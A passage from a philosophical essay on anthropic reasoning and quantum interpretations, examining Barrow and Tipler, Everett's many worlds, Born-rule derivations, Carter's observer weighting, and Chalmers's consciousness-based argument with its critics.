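where c is the speed of light. If the universe contained only matter and expanded forever, the integral would be infinite and there would be no horizon. But if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, a(t) eventually grows exponentially and the horizon is only about 17 billion light years away. Barrow and Tipler accept the consequence on page 668: a positive cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, rules out indefinite survival.

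A team at Yonsei University in Seoul questioned in 2025 whether the universe's expansion is accelerating, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) agrees. It is less clear that dark energy is constant. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) describes new evidence of change, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory of cosmology. However, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that an earlier case for weakening dark energy relied on combined datasets, and that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

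If dark energy faded enough for the acceleration to end, the horizon could disappear. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch". A collapse alone would not make the Ultimate Observer possible, because collapsing universes normally have event horizons too. Barrow and Tipler suggest (p. 673) that intelligent life would have to steer the collapse of the entire universe to remove these horizons. The proposal is possible, but the evidence gives little reason to expect the kind of universe it requires.

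### A device with a memory

Barrow and Tipler prefer the answer that states never collapse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Everett wanted to apply quantum mechanics to the whole universe, which has no outside observer to collapse its state. He therefore kept unitary evolution and dropped collapse.

On pages 472 to 478 Barrow and Tipler illustrate the theory with a device whose memory has three states: n (nothing recorded yet), u ("up") and d ("down"). Once it has measured our electron, the joint state is, as before,

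a|up⟩|u⟩ + b|down⟩|d⟩.

In each component, the memory contains exactly one result. Everett would say that the device reads "up" relative to the electron being up, and "down" relative to the electron being down. The components are equally real, and each is now a branch, or world.

Could a better device notice the split? Suppose a second device has two memory slots, one for the electron's spin and one for what the first device recorded. We require only that it works correctly whenever both are definite. Linearity then gives

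a|up⟩|u⟩|u,u⟩ + b|down⟩|d⟩|d,d⟩.

Neither branch contains the record |u,d⟩ or a record that there are two branches. The second device could also be a part of someone's brain that checks the rest of their memory, so the same reasoning explains why we never notice ourselves splitting. It also explains why two observers always agree even though neither has caused a collapse. Everett compared the complaint that we feel no split to the old one that we do not feel the Earth move. Only interference between the branches could reveal the other branch, and decoherence suppresses this interference.

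Critics often object that the theory multiplies whole universes for the sake of one electron. Barrow and Tipler reply that only the device splits. If we include the rest of the Universe, the state after the measurement is

(a|up⟩|u⟩ + b|down⟩|d⟩)|everything else⟩,

in which the last factor is the same as before. When Einstein said he could not believe that a mouse changes the universe by looking at it, Everett answered that "only the mouse is affected".

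This is right at the moment of measurement, but light and air soon carry away different traces of the two readings, so "everything else" becomes entangled too and the split spreads. Bryce DeWitt, the physicist who popularised the theory, wrote that events in remote galaxies split our own world into "myriads of copies". Barrow and Tipler give a better defence on page 496, where they argue that many worlds adds things but removes the law of collapse, and that Copernicus's astronomy also required vast and apparently useless spaces.

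### Does natural selection choose the worlds?

The theory still needs to specify what counts as a branch, because we can write the same quantum state as a sum in many ways. Define two unusual states of the device's memory, |+⟩ = (|u⟩ + |d⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|u⟩ − |d⟩)/√2. Then the state after the measurement is also equal to

[(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩)|+⟩ + (a|up⟩ − b|down⟩)|−⟩]/√2.

This division also has two components, but their weights are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, and the device has no definite reading in either. The mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer one division over the other, which is known as the preferred basis problem. DeWitt's version of many worlds did not solve this problem, so it could not specify when a world splits, a flaw about as serious as not knowing when a state collapses.

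Barrow and Tipler argue on pages 478 and 479 that evolution must determine which quantities our senses measure, because quantum theory does not. They call this "the most important role WAP plays in quantum mechanics" (WAP is the weak anthropic principle). If a tiger is definitely in a certain place, a person whose senses fail to register this will probably be eaten, so natural selection favours senses that correctly record where things are. When a person with such senses meets a tiger in a superposition of two places, the linearity of quantum mechanics implies that the person splits into two, each of whom reacts sensibly to the tiger they see.

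Carter (2004), in *Micro-Anthropic Principle for Quantum theory*, similarly suggests that a pixel on a screen is naturally "on" or "off" because engineers designed it that way, and that a cat is naturally awake or asleep because of its evolutionary history.

This is a plausible explanation of our senses, but it doesn't explain the branches. Natural selection needs animals that are in definite places and that definitely live or die, so it already presupposes a division into branches with tigers and people in them. Barrow and Tipler discuss an example on pages 485 to 487 that supports this objection. A radioactive nucleus emits an alpha particle as a wave spreading in all directions, but in a cloud chamber we see a single straight track. When the particle excites one atom, it becomes overwhelmingly likely to excite others almost exactly in line with it, within about 10⁻⁵ radians. The quantum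 state divides into many branches with one straight track each, and natural selection plays no part in this division.

Decoherence is the more general answer, because it also applies to a rock on a lifeless planet. Forces depend on where things are, so air and light constantly record positions. They would destroy a superposition such as |+⟩ almost at once, while u and d survive and leave many records throughout their surroundings. Natural selection is then needed only to explain why, among the many stable quantities, our senses track the ones they do.

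Decoherence does not pick out an exact division into worlds, and the philosopher David Wallace thinks it need not. For Wallace, a world is a pattern in the quantum state, much as a tiger is a pattern in a collection of atoms, and there is no exact number of worlds. David Baker and Ruth Kastner raise a harder problem, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Decoherence makes the interference between branches very small, but not zero. If we ignore it because small coefficients mean small probabilities, we have already used the Born rule. Wallace's followers could reply that a small disturbance leaves the patterns nearly intact, but they would still have to explain why the size of a coefficient is the right measure of "small".

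### Probability with ten spins

Suppose the device measures ten electrons, all prepared like ours, and stores the results in ten memory slots. There is then one branch for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. We can count the records equally, or weight each by its squared coefficient, which is the product of a factor of 0.6 for each "up" and 0.4 for each "down".

| Number of "ups" | Number of records | Share, counted equally | Share by Born weight |
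|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 12.1% |

If every record counts equally, the coefficients make no difference, and five "ups" is the most common number, just as it would be if the chances were even. By Born weight, the most likely number is six, which is what experiments support. With 1,000 electrons, physicists would find about 600 "ups", but fewer than one record in a billion has that many or more.

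Barrow and Tipler's answer, on pages 481 and 482, uses a theorem by James Hartle, David Finkelstein and Neill Graham. As the number of electrons goes to infinity, the proportion of "ups" approaches 0.6 in all worlds except a set of "measure zero". The theorem is correct, but it measures sets of worlds by their squared coefficients. If we measured them by counting, the worlds with 60 per cent "ups" would be the ones with measure zero. The argument therefore assumes what it was meant to prove, that we should base our expectations on squared coefficients. It also applies only to infinitely many electrons. Barrow and Tipler acknowledge that in any finite experiment some worlds have the wrong statistics, and ask why we are not in one.

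Barrow and Tipler quote DeWitt's suggestion that life may fail to evolve where the usual statistical laws break down. This is a real use of the weak anthropic principle, and it could well remove branches in which atoms and stars always behave abnormally. But it does not remove a branch where everything was normal until a physicist measured 1,000 electrons and found 500 "ups". The physicist is still alive in that branch, and by simple counting almost all the physicists who do the experiment are in branches like it.

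David Deutsch and Wallace ask instead how a rational person who believes in many worlds should bet. In outline, their argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the two coefficients are equal. One bet pays a dollar on "up" and another pays a dollar on "down". If someone pays the winner and then erases all trace of the spin, both bets lead to exactly the same quantum state, so it would be irrational to prefer either.
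2. Now take our electron, and let another device divide the "up" branch into three equal parts and the "down" branch into two. All five parts have a squared coefficient of 0.2, so by the first step they deserve equal weight.
3. Three of the five contain "up". If the extra division makes no difference to what the bet is worth, "up" deserves a weight of 0.6.

This improves considerably on the frequency argument. It also gives a reason not to count branches. Random events in the surroundings constantly divide them, so the figure of 1,024 applies to the simplified model and not to a real laboratory.

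Critics have attacked the derivation's assumptions about rationality. Peter Lewis argues that Wallace's extra axiom is a substantial claim about how to act in a branching universe, rather than a general rule of reason. Huw Price points out that someone with several future selves might reasonably care about all of them, whichever one they expect to become. David Albert thinks the project answers the wrong question. It tells us how to bet if we already believe the theory, but we want to know why experiments show the frequencies they do. Ten "downs" in a row would normally make us doubt that the chance of "up" was 0.6. On many worlds, someone was certain to see that record, and it is hard to see why they should doubt anything. The derivation makes the Born rule a sensible policy for people who already believe the theory, but it leaves Albert's question open.

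### Carter's weighting of observers

Brandon Carter, who introduced the strong anthropic principle in 1974, argues in *Anthropic interpretation of quantum theory* (2003) that Everett's theory contradicts itself, because Everett calls the branches equally real and then gives them unequal weights without explaining what the weights mean. Carter treats the weights as ordinary probabilities. In his own interpretation, the quantum state is only a tool for prediction and only perceptions are real.

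These are probabilities of finding oneself having a particular perception, on the assumption that one does not know in advance who one is, or at what moment of life. Carter proposes that

probability of a perception ∝ S × (its Born probability),

where S is the amount of information the mind processes in that perception. It is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of alternatives the mind can distinguish.

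In Carter's example from 2004, Schrödinger's cat can only be awake or dreaming, which gives S = log₂ 2 = 1. Its owner can see the cat awake, see it asleep, dream that it is awake or dream that it is asleep, which gives S = log₂ 4 = 2. One is therefore twice as likely to be the owner as the cat. The alternatives within each mind are equally probable, so each of the six perceptions has a probability of 1/6.

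The logarithm also helps answer an objection by the philosopher John Leslie. If branches keep multiplying and all count equally, we should expect to find ourselves near the very end of our lives, when there are the most branches. Carter replies that the number of alternatives in a mind does not keep growing, because adults forget as well as learn, and that the logarithm reduces the effect of any growth that does occur.

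Under Carter's proposal, the chances for our electron stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because seeing "up" and seeing "down" involve the same amount of information and S cancels. Those chances come from the Born rule, which Carter assumes. S matters only when the perceptions contain different amounts of information. If "up" left the observer awake with S = 2 and "down" left her dreaming with S = 1, the odds would be 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, so the chance of having the waking perception would be 0.75. Carter's work is therefore a theory of which observer one should expect to be, and at which moment. It does not explain why branches have the weights they do. The later paper *Classical Anthropic Everett model* (2012) also multiplies a measure for observers by a measure for physical events.

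### The wave function of the Universe

In sections 7.4 and 7.5 Barrow and Tipler apply many worlds to a simple closed universe filled with radiation, where each branch has its own maximum radius. Under the weak anthropic principle every positive radius is allowed, so branches too small and short-lived for life also exist. If all radii are also equally probable, ours is almost certain to be enormous, which would explain why space looks so nearly flat. Under the strong principle lifeless branches do not exist, so the wave function must be zero below some minimum radius. If that minimum is comparable to the radius of our own branch, it would considerably affect the expansion we observe, and Barrow and Tipler conclude that observation could in principle tell the weak version from the strong. But nobody knows the minimum radius, and the model leaves out dark energy. Cosmic inflation, a brief burst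 of very rapid early expansion, would also explain the flatness.

### Gardner's review

The science writer Martin Gardner reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in May 1986. Barrow and Tipler credit Gardner with being the first to see that Wheeler's reasoning might lead to an Ultimate Observer, but his review is scathing. He calls the weak principle a trivial tautology, like inferring from your own existence that your parents met. He says many worlds avoids collapse at a "horrendous price", because the entire universe splits at every instant. In response to Wheeler's view, he sees no reason why a bee could not make the moon real if a mouse can. He renames the final principle the "Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle", or CRAP.

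The first complaint is too hasty, since Dicke used a truism of this kind to undermine a serious theory of gravity. The second leaves out Barrow and Tipler's argument that only the device splits, although Gardner's picture is less unfair than they would like because entanglement spreads. The bee is a good objection to any view that observers create reality, because there is no obvious point in the animal kingdom where that power would begin. Gardner's joke about the final principle also looks more justified now, because Barrow and Tipler offered the principle as a claim that physics could test, and the accelerating expansion of the universe counts against it.

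## Chalmers's argument from consciousness to many worlds

After someone measures our electron and reads the dial, Everett's theory gives the state

a|up⟩|brain sees up⟩ + b|down⟩|brain sees down⟩.

Everett assumed that this state contains two observers, each with an ordinary experience. But it might contain one observer with a blurred experience of both results, or no observer at all. The Schrödinger equation has no term for experience, so it cannot determine which of these is correct. In chapter 10 of *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) argues that a theory of consciousness can, and that the theory he had already developed for other reasons supports Everett.

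Those other reasons matter because the main attraction of Everett's theory is its simplicity, and Chalmers accepts (p. 349) that a law of consciousness invented just to rescue the theory would remove much of that simplicity.

### From organisation to experience

Chalmers holds that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, which laws of nature connect to physical processes. The argument depends on one such law, and many people who think that experience is physical would accept it too. In outline:

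1. Any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience (p. 249).
2. A system that implements the right computation has that organisation.
3. If a brain in state P implements a computation, so does a brain in a superposition of P with states orthogonal to P (p. 350).
4. So a superposed brain gives rise to every total experience that its components would have produced separately.
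5. Each of these is everything that some subject experiences at that time, so they belong to different subjects.

A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how these states depend on one another and on inputs. What the parts are made of does not matter. To support the first premise, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, at some stage the person would see only a faint pink while sincerely claiming to see bright red. If silicon produced different experiences, one could switch a circuit back and forth between neurons and chips, and the person's experience would flip between, say, red and blue without the person noticing. Both results are hard to believe, but neither is a contradiction, so the premise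 is plausible but unproven.

In the second premise, a physical system implements a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that causes and effects in the system follow the computation's rules. This condition is hard to meet for anything complex, and Chalmers argues in chapter 9 that it captures functional organisation almost exactly.

The third premise is the one that involves quantum mechanics. Two states are orthogonal if a measurement could tell them apart with certainty, as it can with |up⟩ and |down⟩. Chalmers's proof uses projection, which means keeping one part of a superposition and deleting the rest. Deleting the "down" part of the state above leaves a|up⟩|brain sees up⟩. This is the state we would have had if the electron had started in |up⟩, except for the factor a, about 0.77, which doesn't affect which neurons fire after which. We can therefore call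 a neuron in the superposed brain "firing, relative to the 'up' part" whenever it is firing in what remains. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, Chalmers argues, these relative states follow one another just as the ordinary states would. The superposed brain therefore has the organisation of someone who sees "up" and, by the same reasoning, also that of someone who sees "down".

Chalmers allows that there may be other subjects besides these, including a "big superposed mind" associated with the whole state (p. 352). He compares asking why one is not that mind to asking why one is not a mouse. He adds that decoherence probably leaves complex, coherent thinking only in the familiar components, so any other minds would be too disorganised to count as persons.

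On this version of Everett's theory, there is one big world in a superposition, and only minds divide (p. 347). The coefficients in the superposition do not affect which minds exist, since chances of 0.99 and 0.01 would give the same two minds as chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Chalmers therefore calls probability the most significant remaining difficulty. He suggests that one is more likely to be a mind in a component with a large coefficient, but leaves open what fact about the world would make this true.

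### Byrne and Hall's objections

Alex Byrne and Ned Hall (1999), in *Chalmers on Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, argue that this reasoning fails and that we should reject every interpretation like Everett's. The physicist Lev Vaidman (2001), in *Byrne and Hall on Everett and Chalmers*, defends many worlds against them, though he agrees that premise 3, read literally, leads to a contradiction. His example is a computer that squares either 5 or 10, and Byrne and Hall's own derivation is somewhat different, but the problem is easy to see with our observer. Let |U⟩ be the brain state of seeing "up" and |D⟩ that of seeing "down", and define

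|R₊⟩ = (|U⟩ + |D⟩)/√2 and |R₋⟩ = (|U⟩ − |D⟩)/√2.

By premise 3, a brain in |R₊⟩ implements the computation that goes with seeing "up". Since |R₋⟩ is orthogonal to |R₊⟩, we can apply premise 3 again, and any superposition of the two implements that computation as well. But

(|R₊⟩ − |R₋⟩)/√2 = |D⟩.

So a brain that simply sees "down" would also contain someone who sees "up", even if the electron had been in |down⟩ all along.

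Chalmers has since accepted that his proof contains a mistake, which Jacques Mallah first pointed out to him. Linearity guarantees that each component contributes to the later state just as it would alone, but not that the contributions stay separate. Suppose that a state A turns into (A + B)/√2 and that B turns into (B − A)/√2. A on its own keeps an A part, but the superposition (A + B)/√2 turns into B, because the two contributions to A cancel. The A part of the superposition therefore does not go through the steps that A would have gone through alone. This cancellation is an example of interference, and premise 3 is false wherever interference is strong.

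To repair the argument, Chalmers proposed restricting the premise to superpositions that have decohered, although he said he had not worked out the details. Once the "up" and "down" components of the brain have decohered, each goes through its own steps almost exactly. |R₊⟩ and |R₋⟩ do not decohere from each other, so they do not qualify as components, and the contradiction disappears.

I think this is the best reply, but it removes an advantage Chalmers claimed for his version. He said that it needs no preferred way of dividing up the quantum state (p. 351), but on this reply decoherence has to provide one. The theory of consciousness still explains why a component with the right organisation has a subject, but not what the components are.

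Vaidman prefers to restrict premise 3 to states that are not themselves superpositions. This also requires a preferred division, which he thinks the theory of consciousness can supply: a state would count as not being a superposition if it goes with a single experience. This risks circularity, because premise 3 was supposed to establish which experiences a state goes with.

Byrne and Hall next object to the argument's starting point, that a brain in the state |U⟩ sees "up". They say we believe this because of ordinary quantum mechanics with collapse. Everett's theory has the same states but a different law of change, so we cannot simply assume that a given state goes with the same belief in both. Vaidman replies that the laws agree between measurements, so in either theory an observer in that state will go on to write "up" in her notebook. This is a strong answer for anyone who accepts premise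 1, which makes experience depend on what the parts of the brain do.

They also object that perception would be almost entirely illusory. Someone seems to see a needle pointing to 10, but in the one big world the needle does not point to any number. That would be awkward, because the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of such readings. Vaidman answers that the needle does point to 10, and that it points to other numbers in parallel worlds. The objection is harder for Chalmers to answer, because he wrote that the separate worlds are "merely in the minds of the subjects" (p. 347). He would do better to drop that remark and accept that needles have branches too.

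Finally, Byrne and Hall complain that Everett's theory has less content than the orthodox one because it gives no probabilities. This objection challenges Chalmers's further claim that the Schrödinger equation and a theory of consciousness together predict the world we see, rather than premises 1 to 5. Vaidman imagines an observer who keeps her eyes closed during the measurement. Before she opens them, there is already one of her in each branch, and neither knows which branch she is in. Each can therefore sensibly be 60 per cent confident of "up", so the probability can be understood as a measure of her uncertainty about which branch she is in. Vaidman admits that the figure of 60 per cent is still a separate postulate, but points out that orthodox quantum mechanics postulates it too.

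### Minds that move by chance

In 1988, David Albert and Barry Loewer had proposed a different way to get probabilities. In their "many minds" theory, the quantum state never collapses, but minds follow their own probabilistic law. When our observer looks at the dial, her mind has a 0.6 chance of going with the "up" component and a 0.4 chance of going with "down". These are real chances about what will happen to her.

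Suppose each person had only one mind, and Alice's and Bob's minds moved independently when they both read the dial. Their minds would end up in the same component with a probability of only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In the other 48 per cent of cases, Alice would talk to a body that behaves just like Bob but has no mind. To avoid this, Albert and Loewer give every brain infinitely many minds, of which 60 per cent go into one component and 40 per cent into the other, so both components contain minds.

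Chalmers takes the theory seriously but thinks it gives up too much (pp. 354–355). Premises 1 to 5 use a law of consciousness that he believes in anyway, whereas nothing outside quantum mechanics suggests that brains have infinitely many minds or that minds move at random. The theory also implies a deep fact about which later mind is mine, though nothing in the physical world or in the memories of those minds determines it. Some people will see this implication as an advantage.

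### Are there minds in Bohm's empty branches?

In Bohmian mechanics, particles occupy one branch of the wave function and the other branches are empty. The particles never affect the wave function, so it evolves exactly as it does in Everett's theory. If our electron goes up, the wave function still has a component in which a brain-shaped pattern reacts to the word "down", remembers it and writes it in a notebook. In 2005 Harvey Brown and David Wallace argued that such patterns are observers if organisation is enough for experience. Bohm's theory would then contain all of Everett's observers, and the particles would only mark one branch. David Deutsch had already described theories of this kind as unacknowledged many-worlds theories.

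Defenders of Bohm usually reply that brains and needles consist of particles. On a view developed by Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì, the wave function is part of the law for how particles move rather than a kind of matter, so it does not have experiences, however complicated it is. This fits Chalmers's definition of implementation, which requires physical states that cause one another.

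The reply is consistent, but the wave function would be an unusual law, because it changes over time and has a detailed structure in which earlier patterns lead to later ones. If a Bohmian concedes that the empty branches have the right organisation but insists that only particles can be conscious, then what a system is made of matters to whether it is conscious, which the argument about silicon chips was meant to rule out. A Bohmian should therefore either deny that patterns in the wave function are causal or reject premise 1.

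Chalmers notices part of this. He writes on page 357 that all the structure of the other components remains in Bohm's pilot wave, and concludes that Everett's theory is less implausible by comparison. His premises support the stronger conclusion that Bohm's theory contains all the observers that Everett's does. If those premises are right, he should not have called Bohm's theory the "least crazy" of the leading interpretations.

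### What Chalmers admits

Chalmers concedes that Everett's interpretation is "almost impossible to believe" (p. 356). It implies that we experience only a tiny part of what exists, and that I have no determinate personal future, because in a minute many minds will have an equal claim to be me. Chalmers's only answer to why I ended up in this branch is that this mind is this one. He draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that being the same person over time consists only in things like memory and psychological continuity. If Parfit is right, there was never a further fact about identity to lose, though Chalmers still finds the conclusion disturbing.

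Chalmers compares Everett's view with Bohm's and with Wigner's, on which consciousness causes collapse. He ranks Everett first, Wigner second and Bohm third, both for craziness and for theoretical merit. Everett's theory is the simplest, and Chalmers says it is also the only one of the three that is local and fits easily with relativity. The others share some of its strangeness. On Wigner's view, for example, the whole universe was in a superposition until the first conscious being appeared.

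Chalmers finds Everett's interpretation "easily the most intellectually appealing", but cannot wholeheartedly believe it. If God made him bet his life, he would bet fairly confidently that experience is fundamental, but might not be brave enough to bet on Everett. In a note, he suggests letting a quantum device choose, with a 0.999 chance of answering that Everett is wrong. If Everett is wrong, Chalmers will almost certainly survive, and if Everett is right, at least one of his successors will. The joke depends on the unsolved problem of probability, because if Everett is right, the Born rule assigns 99.9 per cent of the weight to successors who lose the bet.

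### A world made of bits

*Reality+* (2022), Chalmers's book about virtual worlds, argues that virtual reality is genuine reality. If we live in a computer simulation, he argues, tables and electrons still exist, but they are made of bits. His argument relies on structuralism. On this view, physics describes an electron by its mathematical relations to other things, so anything with the right structure, including a process in a computer, is an electron. Chalmers borrows Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", but his argument does not require Wheeler's idea that observers help to create the universe.

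This reasoning also applies to a quantum world. A table whose most fundamental description is a superposed wave function is still a table, just as one made of bits is, as long as it has the right structure. If so, Chalmers has a better answer to Byrne and Hall's complaint about illusory perception than he had in 1996. A decohered component with the structure of a needle pointing to 10 would contain a real needle pointing to 10, and the branches would not exist only in people's minds.

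We cannot use structuralism to determine which interpretation is true, because one could simulate a world with collapse, with Bohm's particles or with neither. But it does pose a problem for the Bohmian reply. A computer that simulated Bohm's theory in full would have to calculate the empty branches as well as the occupied one. All the branches would then be patterns of bits in the same memory, and it would be hard to say why only one of them contained people.

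The argument also does not give consciousness a role in collapse. The book discusses people whose brains are outside the virtual world they live in, as in the film *The Matrix*. Their minds would act on the virtual physics from outside, much as Descartes thought minds act on bodies. This illustrates how a non-physical mind could affect a physical world, but a theory of collapse would also have to specify when collapse happens and to what.

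### How Chalmers's position changed

*The Conscious Mind* does not dispute that every physical event has a physical explanation, which leaves consciousness no role in physics. The book's 1995 manuscript gives several reasons for not adopting the idea that consciousness causes collapse, although Chalmers says there that it deserves very serious consideration. The idea does not fit the experiments if even simple systems are conscious, as he suspected they are. Nobody had a good theory of what kind of effect on consciousness triggers collapse, and any collapse is hard to reconcile with relativity. He also thought the idea presupposes dualism.

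By 2003, in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, Chalmers was treating a mind that acts on the physical world as a serious option, partly because collapse would leave room for one. In 2021 he and Kelvin McQueen published a model meant to supply the missing theory of what triggers collapse. They do not think their view requires dualism, and they set aside its conflict with relativity as a problem for collapse theories in general.

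Chalmers and McQueen's main example also fits badly with the 1996 argument. It uses integrated information theory, which implies that a conventional computer could run a perfect simulation of a brain and have almost no consciousness. If that is true, premise 1 is false. They say, though, that other theories of consciousness could replace it. When they mention their sympathy for many worlds, they cite chapter 10 of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*. The main argument of *Reality+*, a year later, is compatible with either view.
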